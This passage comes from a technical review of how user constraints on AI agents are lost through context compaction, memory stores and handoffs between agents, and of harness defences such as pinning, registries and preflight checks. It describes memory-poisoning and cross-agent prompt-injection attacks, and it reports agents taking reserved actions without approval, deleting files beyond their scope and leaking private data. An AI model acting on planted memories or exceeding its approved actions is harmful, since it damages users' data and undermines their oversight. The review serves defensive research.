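A rule tied to a file path may be missing from context when the agent needs it. Suppose a rule for the database folder forbids changing the live database by hand. Claude Code loads the rule when the agent reads or edits a file in that folder. The agent can change the live database with a typed command without opening any of those files, so after compaction it could do so without the rule in context. Anthropic advises moving a rule that must persist to the main CLAUDE.md. The rule is still only text for the model to read, and Anthropic recommends a hook for actions that the harness must block.

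Compaction can also happen while the user is away. Soldani notes that, by default, Claude Code summarises a conversation that has reached 200,000 tokens if the user leaves it for about an hour. The summary may omit instructions the user gave before leaving.

### The Compaction Cliff

A harness that summarises instruction files instead of reloading them preserves their constraints poorly. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) compared ten ways of shortening 50 agent configurations collected from public GitHub repositories, which contained 622 constraints in total. The methods included cutting the text at a fixed point, compressing it with one of four language models, and the researchers' own method, TypeCompact.

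In repeated rounds on 20 of the configurations, Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Code's compaction command and an instruction to keep every safety rule verbatim, preserved 53% of the constraints after one round at a 50% target and 10% after five. A steady loss of 47% per round would have left 4%, so the later rounds removed a smaller share of the remaining constraints on average than the first. The other three models kept 45% to 52% in one round. On the full set of 50, keeping only the first part of the text preserved 50% of the constraints and keeping only the last part preserved 58%, so by this measure the models protected constraints no better than simple truncation.

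These figures are relevant to rules that exist only in the message history and to memory systems that consolidate entries by rewriting them. They don't describe the main CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, because the harness reloads that file intact.

TypeCompact uses a classifier to label each line as a constraint, procedure, belief, preference or past event. It then copies constraints and procedures word for word and compresses the rest. It kept all the constraints after one round at the 50% target and 96% over five rounds. The scoring method largely guarantees this result, because it counts the constraints that the classifier labelled, and TypeCompact copies those lines unchanged.

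The main risk is that the classifier misses a constraint. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 62% of 50 safety rules as constraints when they were written as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking it instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised this to 90%. The classifier could easily label the note that begins "Email preference" as a preference, which TypeCompact is allowed to compress.

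After each compaction, a verifier extracts the negation and the forbidden thing from every labelled constraint, then searches the output for them. If they are missing, it restores the original line. If the line doesn't fit, it marks the output as unsafe. At the 50% target, the verifier restored 27 constraints and marked no outputs as unsafe.

The verifier matters more when space is short. In configurations where constraints and procedures made up over 40% of the text, TypeCompact marked 28% of the outputs as unsafe and kept every labelled constraint in the others. Without the verifier, the same configurations appeared to keep everything but lost an average of 57% of the constraints. A harness can respond to an unsafe mark by allowing more space or stopping, but the verifier does not flag the loss of a constraint that the classifier never labelled.

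Zerhoudi and colleagues also changed retrieval to find constraints without relying on their similarity to the request. Each constraint has a scope, the set of topics it covers, and the system returns it ahead of all ordinary results whenever the request shares a topic with that scope. In a collection of 1,033 items, this put 96% of the applicable constraints in the first 20 results, compared with 67% for similarity search alone. It would still fail on "free up space" if the request's topic were "storage" and the note's scope were only "email", so the assistant has to give the note the right scope when writing it.

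### Memory poisoning

All the losses described so far can happen without an attacker. In memory poisoning, untrusted content such as a web page or an email becomes a stored instruction or fact and affects the agent's behavior in a later session. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for attackers who can alter the memory store directly. More recent tests assume only that the attacker controls something the agent reads, since the agent then writes the harmful note itself. A planted note that deletions no longer need approval could replace or compete with the user's constraint.

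*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table gives the share of cases in which the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended result.

| Defence | One openly harmful entry | Entries harmful only together | Entry dormant until a certain task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 44% | 17% | 72% |
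| Consistency check before storing | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model judges each entry before storing | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Ranking, consistency check and novelty filter combined | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks at write time inherently miss some harmful memory entries, because these look harmless until the agent combines them or meets a task that triggers them. This is convincing for entries that are harmful only in combination, but too strong for entries that lie dormant until a triggering task. The consistency check prevented nearly two thirds of the successful attacks that used dormant entries, and it lowered accuracy on clean tasks by less than one percentage point.

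False statements are harder to screen out than injected instructions because they contain no instruction to detect. In *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a screen caught 83% of injected instructions, but false statements amounting to 1.2% of the stored material still cut accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. Ranking entries by source at read time made no detectable difference, which fits the weak overall result for ranking in *MemPoison*.

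#### Source labels, with and without enforcement

A stronger approach limits what an untrusted entry can do. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items per model in documents such as suppliers' emails. The software labelled the user's statements as trusted and the model's notes from outside documents as untrusted. In one condition, the model only saw the labels. In another, the software also enforced them, so an untrusted entry could not lead to a payment or data transfer unless the user confirmed it.

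Without a defence, planted items caused a wrong action in 2% of cases with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% with Llama 4 Maverick. A keyword filter on memory writes had no effect, because the text that persists is the model's own notes. Visible labels reduced the rate to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. With enforcement, no attack succeeded on five models. About 5% succeeded on Llama, all because the simulated user approved a bad request. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often against labels alone.

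When a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases, so the user's statement was fairly safe as long as it stayed separate. But with labels alone, the software merged entries on the same topic and gave the merged entry the lowest trust level and the earliest expiry date. As a result, the user's own statements became untrusted and expired. Even with no attacker, 80 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 155 exchanges with the user were about information the user had already supplied. Motwani tested account and contact details, but a user's constraint would become untrusted in the same way if the software merged it with a note from a web page. The enforced condition avoided this by never merging entries with different trust levels.

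Even when nobody was attacking, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the assistant completed correctly without involving the user, from between 89% and 100% to 86% for every model. Each legitimate fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, reports that a similar design stopped all 1,152 attacks, 38.2% of which succeeded on an undefended agent, and completed as many legitimate tasks as the undefended agent did. According to Motwani, though, that design also asks the user to confirm outside content once, so the equal completion rate doesn't account for the user's effort.

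Labels also help with cleanup. When Motwani withdrew the documents containing planted items, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained in the undefended stores because the notes did not record where they came from. With labels, none remained. Expiry is cruder because it removed untrusted entries after 20 sessions, including legitimate ones that the agent still needed. If the same rule applied to the user's own constraints, they would expire without anyone having revoked them.

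#### Quarantine on ordinary traffic

A quarantine withholds entries that a check flags as suspect. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how often this happens in conversations with no attack. A model that screened each message before storage blocked 9 of 2,250. A model that screened memories at retrieval dropped 2.2% of those it judged. Because it judged memories again at every retrieval, 14.9% of questions had at least one memory withheld. A blind audit found a good reason for only 2 of 50 sampled drops.

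The retrieval screen had no detectable effect on answer accuracy and added 3.0% to token use. This is less reassuring for constraints than for facts because, as with compaction, scores can hold steady while constraints disappear. An order such as "always ask first" also looks more like a planted instruction than a note about someone's holiday, so the screen may drop constraints more often than ordinary memories. Bhowmik's test questions were about past conversations, so the results can't show whether this happens.

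## How constraints weaken in messages between agents

### What the receiving agent sees

An agent that takes over part of a task usually works from a message about it, without the conversation in which the user set the conditions. In Claude Code, for example, an agent can delegate work to a subagent that starts with its own context. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a custom subagent gets its own system prompt, basic details such as the working directory and, by default, CLAUDE.md. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, start without CLAUDE.md to keep research fast and inexpensive. If the user said "don't touch the billing folder" in the conversation, a subagent will ordinarily know this only if the first agent includes it in the assignment. When the subagent finishes, only its final message goes back to the first agent, according to Anthropic's guide for developers.

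Permissions enforced by the harness are safer because they don't depend on a model passing them on. Built-in subagents inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, and the Explore subagent cannot write or edit files.

A constraint can also fail when an agent has the rule but doesn't receive the fact that triggers it. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a bank's policy manual and had them handle customer checks as a single agent, a pipeline of three agents, or a coordinating agent with subagents. All the agents had the manual, but each saw only its own tool results and the messages it received. When a relevant fact had to cross two handoffs, the pipeline lost it in 9 of 16 cases with Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, and the coordinated team lost it in 22 of 26. With gpt-4.1-mini, the pipeline lost it in 1 of 30 cases and the coordinated team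 in 1 of 18.

The lost facts made some decisions too lenient and others too strict. In one task, the deciding agent was never told about a hidden owner, so it did not have that person screened. In another, it was never told that a customer's birth date and nationality ruled out a match with a politically exposed person, so it escalated the case needlessly. However, only 8 of 596 runs fully complied with the policy, and the single agent also did badly. The study is therefore better evidence of what gets lost in messages than of how much dividing a task worsens decisions.

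### Facts that arrive without their limits

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios in which a message had to carry both the facts the next agent needed and limits on their use, such as "do not include in the final report". The models kept most limits when they had room to write. When they had to fit the message into 25 words, each model dropped between 25% and 39% of the limits entirely but none of the needed facts. Labelling the limits as instructions instead of context made no consistent difference.

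The same researchers then held the sensitive fact constant and varied the wording of the limit attached to it. The table shows in how many of 48 outputs the receiving agent disclosed the fact.

| Limit in the message | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A request to consider not disclosing it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
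| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A polite request worked nearly as well as an order, so a firm tone matters less than whether the receiving agent can tell what not to do. An agent that rewrites "don't mention the therapy appointment" as "handle the calendar with discretion" removes most of the protection, because the new message sounds careful but doesn't specify what to avoid. The receiving agent is unlikely to supply the missing limit. In a manual review of 40 handoffs that started without any limit, the model added one in only three.

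However, a good handoff can make a constraint more effective than full access to the original conversation does, by putting the constraint where the next agent will use it. Agents that could read the whole conversation, including its limits, disclosed the fact in 20 of 48 outputs with GPT-5-mini and 11 of 48 with DeepSeek. Agents that received a message with an explicit limit disclosed it in two and one, respectively.

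### From requirement to caveat

Constraints also loosen in handoffs, in the way Santos-Grueiro described for compaction. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent finds that a summary for a vendor still needs security approval before it leaves the company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

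Sun and colleagues tested this in three steps. A reviewer with the full record identified an unresolved obstacle, called a blocker. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions. An executor, which could not see the full policy or the approval records, then chose an action. The researchers described each blocker in four parts: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve the matter, and what the agent may safely do meanwhile. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 main episodes, so any loss occurred in the handoff or execution steps.

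The study measured two outcomes. The first is whether the handoff was "deactivated", meaning that it no longer made the action depend on resolving the blocker. This can happen because the blocker is missing, because it has become a caveat, or because the message lacks parts needed to act on it. The second is whether the executor chose a forbidden action. In the 336 direct-state controls, where the handoff carried the original blocker forward unchanged, no handoff was deactivated and the executor never chose a forbidden action. The other conditions belong to five families.

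| Family | Change to the message | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shortened over several handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression | Shortened within a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Plan assimilation | Blocker folded into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Plan assimilation | Deadline placed before the blocker | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Convergence | Repeated description of the risk as low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
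| Convergence | Apparent consensus to go ahead | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Ownership deferral | Unresolved approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Ownership deferral | Summary of who is responsible | 34.2% | 30.8% |
| Precedent substitution | Similar past case offered in place of approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

These rates don't predict how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the conditions were designed to encourage the models to weaken the blocker. In the multi-stage conditions, a single model response simulated the whole chain. Small tests with separate agents in AutoGen and LangGraph, eight episodes per condition, produced similar results. The executor was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-blocking, so once the blocker had become a caveat, going ahead was close to following instructions.

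The models also differed a great deal. Across all conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode deactivated 64.8% of blockers and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action.

#### Why the worst-damaged messages did less harm

Multihop compression deactivated nearly every blocker, yet it led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral, partly because deactivated messages differ in what they lose. Compressed handoffs lost the stop status in 86.1% of cases and the approver in 88.9%, but lost the safe alternative in only 54.2%. A message that has lost the word "stop" but still suggests requesting approval counts as deactivated, even though it gives the executor something safe to do.

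Ownership deferral gives the executor a reason to proceed. In Sun and colleagues' example, an old note looks like authorisation, and the duty to check for approval passes to the executor, but no one is named as responsible for it. If every forbidden action followed a deactivated handoff, about 33% of deactivated handoffs led to a forbidden action under multihop compression, compared with about 79% under ownership deferral.

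Their repair tests support this explanation. With damaged handoffs, executors chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Adding only the missing prerequisite lowered the rate slightly, to 73.4%, while adding only the safe alternative lowered it to 10.9% and adding only the stop label lowered it to zero. Executors evidently may not wait even when the handoff says that approval is missing.

Still, the two conditions come from different parts of the study, with 72 and 120 episodes, and differ in more than the kind of damage. Compression is not reliably the milder fault, since the rate of forbidden actions reached 83.3% in a separate set of compression tests where the handoffs also stressed agreement about delivery. Sun and colleagues did not measure how often the approver's identity was lost under ownership deferral, where it would have been most informative. The 88.9% figure for compression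 is also uncertain, because the automatic checker for this measure agreed with a panel of model judges only 65% of the time.

An executor can behave safely even when the message it receives is damaged. In another test, the researchers reused 64 damaged handoffs and told the executor to check for visible authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although 95.3% of the handoffs were still deactivated. Another agent given the same messages without that instruction might take the forbidden action. Restoring all four parts of the messages eliminated forbidden actions and raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%.

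### Longer chains and deeper hierarchies

Whether each further handoff loses more information depends on the model and on what it has to pass on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model relayed information through six handoffs with recall still at least 97.3%. For most message formats, the remaining loss occurred mainly when the model first wrote the information down. That experiment measured whether information survived, and *Facts Without Rules* found that models preserve information better than limits on its use. In the latter paper's three-handoff test, these limits faded considerably when later agents recalled only part of the earlier message. Disclosures did not rise steadily, because the sensitive fact sometimes disappeared along with its limit.

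*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do. In each of its 600 office tasks, agents are asked to do some preparatory work but need the user's approval for certain actions. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has a tool that can fax it. Nobody attacks the system, so the only incentive to exceed the limits is to finish the job.

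A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. In teams with a supervisor, the rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three, while the share of tasks completed rose by only 4.6 percentage points. Networks of equal agents took reserved actions in less than 1% of tasks but completed only 86.1% of tasks, compared with 97.1% for the supervised teams. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

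Xu and colleagues' case study suggests that the failures depend on both coordination and the underlying model, although the researchers attribute them to coordination rather than the model. A team with a strong lead agent and weaker workers took reserved actions in 12.5% of tasks, while a team in which every agent used the strong model did so in 0.6%.

They also describe an incident from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to an agent with full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. That explanation leaves open whether the subagent's instructions included the limit to one folder.

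### Private data in messages nobody audits

An agent can also break a constraint by sending a message that tells another agent something it doesn't need to know. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this, and the recorded runs that Li and colleagues replayed with added checks came from it. It has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents can see 29 private fields but need only three. A leak occurs when any unneeded field appears in a channel. For instance, one scheduling agent passed a patient's complete medical record to the agent that verified the booking, then sent the user an appointment confirmation that contained no leak.

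Five models produced 4,979 valid runs, each with a single-agent version and a two-agent version with a coordinator and a worker. In the two-agent version, private data leaked at least once into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into messages between the agents in 68.8%, and into shared memory in 46.7%. The single agent leaked data into its final output in 43.2% of runs, so splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output but exposed more data inside the system.

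In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs (41.7%) that El Yagoubi and colleagues report, the final output was clean but a message or the shared memory contained a leak. A leak appeared somewhere in 68.9% of runs and in the output in 27.2%, so checking only the output misses about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues understate this when they write that such checks miss "41.7% of violations", because 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those without leaks.

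These leaks may not all be harmful, because *AgentLeak* applies a strict standard of data minimisation, under which a worker's unnecessary access counts as a leak even if no outsider ever sees the data. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge the difference between breaking that policy and an actual breach. For a company that trusts its internal agents and secures its logs, the 68.8% figure measures over-sharing and potential exposure. The five models tested are also old by now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, in 28.1% of runs for messages and 3.3% for final outputs, and Mistral Large leaked most, in 96.2% and 47.5%.

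Attacks do not explain the high rate of 68.8%, since the paper's breakdown shows 69.3% for runs without an attack and 66.3% for those with the strongest attacks. The paper nonetheless attributes the gap between 68.8% and the 28% to 35% found in smaller tests of individual frameworks to adversarial scenarios.

Telling the agents to protect privacy mainly changed what they told the user. In a smaller set of runs without attacks, a privacy instruction cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 19% but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A prototype filter on the internal channels reduced leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some workers needed information that the filter removed.

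### Harm that no single agent can see

A handoff that divides a task among agents can make a constraint useless. Suppose a user sets a limit of $100 and an agent asks three others to buy one item each. If each item costs $40, each purchase looks acceptable to the agent making it. Only an agent that knows the whole plan can see that the total of $120 exceeds the limit.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied a similar effect on the safety behaviour that models learn in training. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 computer tasks with instructions that sound harmless but cause harm when carried out, for example because an email attachment contains malicious code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks when working alone and in 92.7% when working in a team of an orchestrator, which split up the task, and an operator, which carried out the pieces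 on screen.

To test whether splitting the task was responsible, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused alone but never refused as an operator in a team. They gave Sonnet, working alone, either the original instruction or all the orchestrator's subtasks. Harm rose from 27.9% with the original instruction to 79.1% with the subtasks. This gap is larger than the average effect because they had chosen tasks on which Sonnet behaved differently alone and in a team. Sonnet had every subtask, so the missing element was the purpose that connected them. When the researchers asked it to reconstruct the user's instruction from the subtasks and work from that, harm reached 86.1%.

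Subtask size also affected whether the orchestrator noticed a problem. In 80 tasks that had produced harm before, Ding and colleagues capped the total at 20 operator steps and varied how many each subtask could take.

| Steps per subtask | Orchestrator turns | Tasks refused by the orchestrator | Tasks refused by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
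| 20 | 1 | 15 | 2 |

When the orchestrator delegated one large subtask, it had to write out the whole plan, such as logging in to a bank and transferring money. With two-step subtasks, it could begin with "type username", which is harmless by itself. The orchestrator also rewrote some dangerous steps or stopped before them when subtasks were larger, which it never did with the smallest ones. It still refused at most 15 of the 80 tasks, and the operator almost never refused. Larger subtasks therefore help modestly when the orchestrator delegates work, but they don't help the operator reliably recognise harm.

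### Instructions that spread between agents

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the accidental loss of constraints described so far from tampering, in which someone deliberately changes a requirement on its way to the next agent or plants a false revision in material that an agent reads. The two need different remedies, because clear and complete wording helps against accidental loss but not against a forgery, which can be just as clear and complete.

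Injected instructions can spread between agents through their ordinary work messages. An agent that reads a web page or document containing a planted instruction may include that instruction in its report as a finding or next step. The receiving agent sees a request from another agent and may have no sign that it came from an untrusted source. If it passes the request on, the instruction can reach agents that never opened the original source, including some with broader permissions. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lee and Tiwari in which injected instructions spread between agents this way. A planted claim that the user has withdrawn a constraint can therefore cause harm well beyond the agent that first read it. Signed messages can reveal changes made in transit, but not a false instruction that the sender accepted before signing.

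### A handoff, before and after

Suppose the owner of an inbox writes to her assistant: "Pick out newsletters to delete. Don't delete any until I've approved the list. If I haven't answered, leave them where they are." The assistant picks out 43 newsletters and passes the job to a second agent with this message: "Please clear out the 43 newsletters below. The owner wants a tidy inbox and will look over the list later."

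| Part of the constraint | What the owner wrote | What the second agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Don't delete any" | "Please clear out" |
| What must happen first | "until I've approved the list" | "will look over the list later" |
| Who decides | The owner | The owner appears, but only as someone who will read the list |
| What to do meanwhile | "leave them where they are" | Nothing |

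The second message still mentions the owner, the list and her review, so it would pass a check for those words. But the review now comes after the deletion. The assistant could have kept all four parts in one sentence: "The owner has not approved this list, so leave every newsletter where it is until she does."

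## Restoring constraints to the agent's context

A harness can put a constraint back into an agent's context after a summary, a memory search or a handoff has left it out. The harness needs a copy of the constraint that these processes cannot alter and a way to decide when to insert it. Four methods do this in different ways.

| Method | What triggers it | What enters the context | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
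| Repetition | A set number of turns or tokens, or an event such as a refused tool call | The constraint or a short reminder of it | A few tokens each time |
| Pinning | Each compaction | The original wording | A protected buffer |
| Extraction | Each user message for storing, each compaction for inserting | A one-sentence version of every stored constraint | A call to a small model for each user message |
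| Retrieval on resumption | A request that starts or resumes a task | The constraints that match the request | A model call for each message and another for each task |

None of them guarantees compliance. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the instruction to wait reduced the number of sessions with deletions only from 30 to 13 in 100. The harness restated it just once, and a session could then run until the context passed 100,000 tokens again. Some of the 13 failures may therefore have happened when the restored instruction was far back in the context.

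### Repeating a constraint at intervals

Gamage proposes repeating a constraint before the agent stops following it, at an interval that depends on the model. The interval is based on the turn at which the model's compliance with the ban on bullet points falls to 50%. Gamage puts that point at 7.1 turns for Qwen 3.5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large 3, and so recommends repeating the constraint at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral.

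These intervals are too long for any constraint that matters, because an agent at the 50% mark already breaks it in half of its write-ups. The estimates are also rough. The 95% confidence interval for Mistral runs from 5.0 to 16.7 turns, and the Qwen figure applies only to runs without extra tool descriptions. With 20 tool descriptions in the context, Qwen followed the ban in 10% of write-ups at turn 5, the earliest turn tested, so a reminder at turn 7 would come too late.

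Gamage calculated the intervals from the decline in compliance and did not test the effect of repeating the constraints. A fresh copy of them near the end of the context should help if attention dilution causes the decline. If the model is instead copying its own earlier lapses, a reminder may help less because those lapses remain in the history.

Turns are a poor unit for the interval because one turn can add ten words or a whole log file. In Gamage's data, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures, while the number of turns had no detectable effect of its own. Gamage therefore suggests converting the interval into a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral.

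A harness can also time reminders by what the agent is doing. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that checks for eight situations after each tool call, such as five or more file reads in a row or a second attempt at a refused call. When it finds one, it inserts a reminder of an instruction the agent already has, and a counter limits how often it can insert each type of reminder. The model followed reminders noticeably more often when the harness sent them as user messages than as system messages. Most of the eight situations are signs that an agent is stuck or has left work unfinished, so a better trigger for the inbox assistant would be its first proposed deletion.

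Users can repeat a constraint themselves, which also makes it more likely to survive compaction. When Wang and colleagues placed the same constraint at several points in a chat history, retention rose quickly up to about 10 repetitions and levelled off at around 30. Few users would repeat a constraint that often, and the harness can do it more reliably.

### Pinning the original wording

Constraint Pinning, proposed by Chen, keeps the constraint away from the summariser altogether. It has four steps:

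1. The harness copies each constraint word for word into a buffer that compaction does not touch.
2. When the context fills up, the harness summarises everything else as usual.
3. It inserts the contents of the buffer into the new context.
4. It checks that the new context still expresses every pinned constraint.

In Chen's main experiment, pinning brought the violation rate after compaction from 30% back to 0%. This held in all seven models, even with hostile content designed to make the summary omit the constraint. The pinned text took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. A second run with twice as many episodes for each of five models also produced no violations.

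An agent could reach 0% by refusing everything, so Chen also tested requests that resembled the forbidden ones but complied with the policy, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the spending limit. With pinning, three models completed 99% of these requests. When the policy was in its original place in an uncompacted history, they completed 90% and refused the rest. Models may be better able to tell what is allowed when the rule is close to the request.

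Placing the policy in the system message worked just as well, but only an operator who controls that message can do this. A prompt that marked outside content as untrusted left violations at 43%, compared with 40% with no defence, because it can't restore a constraint that the summary has dropped.

Chen's test, where pinning achieved 0%, was easier than the inbox experiment, which had 13 failures. Chen's agent received one request straight after compaction and answered with a single tool call, so the pinned rule was always recent. The inbox agents kept working for many steps, and they ran on gpt-oss-120b, which Chen did not test. Chen also put the policy in a turn of its own, where it is easy for a harness to find. Constraints are harder to identify in ordinary conversation, and Chen notes that pinning can't protect a condition that the user only implied.

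### Extracting constraints as the user states them

Wang and colleagues built an extractor to find constraints in conversation, and tested it on CONPACT. It runs alongside the agent:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives. It also sees the assistant's previous message, to make sense of phrases like "do that going forward", and the constraints already stored, to avoid duplicates.
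2. The model judges whether an instruction would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If this is uncertain, it discards the instruction.
3. For each constraint it keeps, the model writes a one-sentence version and quotes the user's words as evidence.
4. The software adds the sentence to a registry outside the conversation. After each compaction, it appends the whole registry to the summary.

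The table shows average results across the compactors. The compliance test again offered a choice of two replies, so guessing would score about 50%.

| History | Retention, summary alone | Retention, registry | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, summary and registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

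Improving the summariser's instructions helped much less. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summariser to preserve every lasting constraint. On chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3-30B. The extractor probably does better because it looks for constraints in one short message at a time, whereas the summariser has to find them in 100,000 tokens. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process all the user messages in a chat history (257 on average).

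Extracting constraints would probably be harder in everyday use than in the test. The constraints in CONPACT began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it almost explicit that they last. Yue's instruction to wait was attached to one job, and the extraction prompt excludes instructions that concern only the current task, so the extractor might well have discarded it. Wang and colleagues could have settled this by trying the extractor in their inbox experiment, but they did not.

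Constraints on actions, the type most likely to prevent irreversible damage, had the lowest retention of the five types, at 88.2%. The extractor reads only user messages, so it would miss a policy in a document or memory file. The retention scores measure how many constraints the extractor found, but not how many passing remarks it stored as lasting rules, which would return to the agent's context after every compaction.

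### Checking that every constraint fits

As a buffer or registry grows, its contents may no longer fit into the space that the harness reserves for them. Santos-Grueiro compared ways of handling this. The simplest design that never ran the model with constraints missing is exact active-policy replay with preflight, where "preflight" means a check before the model runs:

1. The harness keeps all policies in a registry outside the conversation, each with its issuer, scope and conditions.
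2. Before each call to the model, it selects every policy that could apply to any action available for the request. It has to select broadly because it doesn't yet know which action the model will propose.
3. It prepares the exact wording of the selected policies.
4. It calls the model only if the whole set fits, and otherwise stops.

Santos-Grueiro tried several designs on 48 cases built to strain the available space.

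| Design | Ran with policies missing | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of active policies, no check | 25 | 0 |
| The same with some extra space | 20 | 0 |
| Replay of active policies, with check | 0 | 25 |
| Replay of all policies, no check | 48 | 0 |
| Replay of all policies, with check | 0 | 48 |

Extra space removed only a fifth of the incomplete cases. The system stayed usable because it selected the active policies; a harness required to replay everything stopped every time.

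Stopping is right when the constraints don't all fit, because a partial list looks complete to the agent. Stopping delays the task, but a deletion may be permanent. Shortening the policies to fit would risk the same weakening that exact replay is meant to prevent. Santos-Grueiro suggests splitting the task, reserving more space, asking a person, or blocking actions outside the system.

The argument for stopping rests more on these possible consequences than on measured harm. The 48 cases show only whether the harness called the model with policies missing, and in Santos-Grueiro's separate behavioural test no agent proposed an unsafe action even when its policy was missing or damaged. Stops should also be less frequent in everyday use than 25 in 48 suggests, since at Chen's 47 tokens per constraint, 10,000 tokens would hold about 200 constraints.

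Santos-Grueiro also describes a fuller design, ControlCapsule, which adds a log of the policies shown to the model and a monitor for its actions. In the overload test, ControlCapsule was no safer than exact replay with the check, and it stopped slightly more often (27 or 31 times, depending on the policies' wording). A developer who only needs to prevent silent omissions can use the simpler design.

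### Retrieving constraints when a task resumes

Users often put a task aside and come back to it after talking about other things. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still apply the original constraint when the user returns to the task. They use the acronym GHOST for cases where an agent overlooks a safety constraint from many turns earlier, without any attack.

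Their benchmark, SCARBench, has 103 scenarios involving files, email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests, and scripts. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a data file "but first create a backup of it". An 84-message chat about topics such as Bauhaus architecture and the literature of Kyoto follows. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. A program checks that the agent deleted the file, that it had successfully backed up the same file first, and that the backup still exists at the end.

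Shen and colleagues ran each scenario under four matched conditions, with a short or long history and a final request that either repeated or omitted the constraint. Each model attempted every version five times. The table shows how often two of the seven models completed the task unsafely.

| History | Final request | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Repeats the constraint | 1.0% | 2.5% |
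| Short | Leaves it out | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| Long | Repeats the constraint | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Long | Leaves it out | 12.4% | 31.1% |

A GHOST event is a pair of long-history runs in which the agent completed the task safely when the request repeated the constraint and unsafely when it didn't. This happened in 11.5% of pairs for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%). Rates for the other models ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B.

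With short histories, GPT-5.5 almost never skipped the required step, though the final request was worded the same as in the long ones. This counts against the reading that a user who asks again without mentioning the backup no longer wants it. The constraint also stayed in the context throughout the long histories, because they held only about 6,000 tokens and the harness did not compact them.

#### How STAR-Guard works

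STAR-Guard, the defence that Shen and colleagues propose, combines restored text with a check in code. In the backup example it works as follows:

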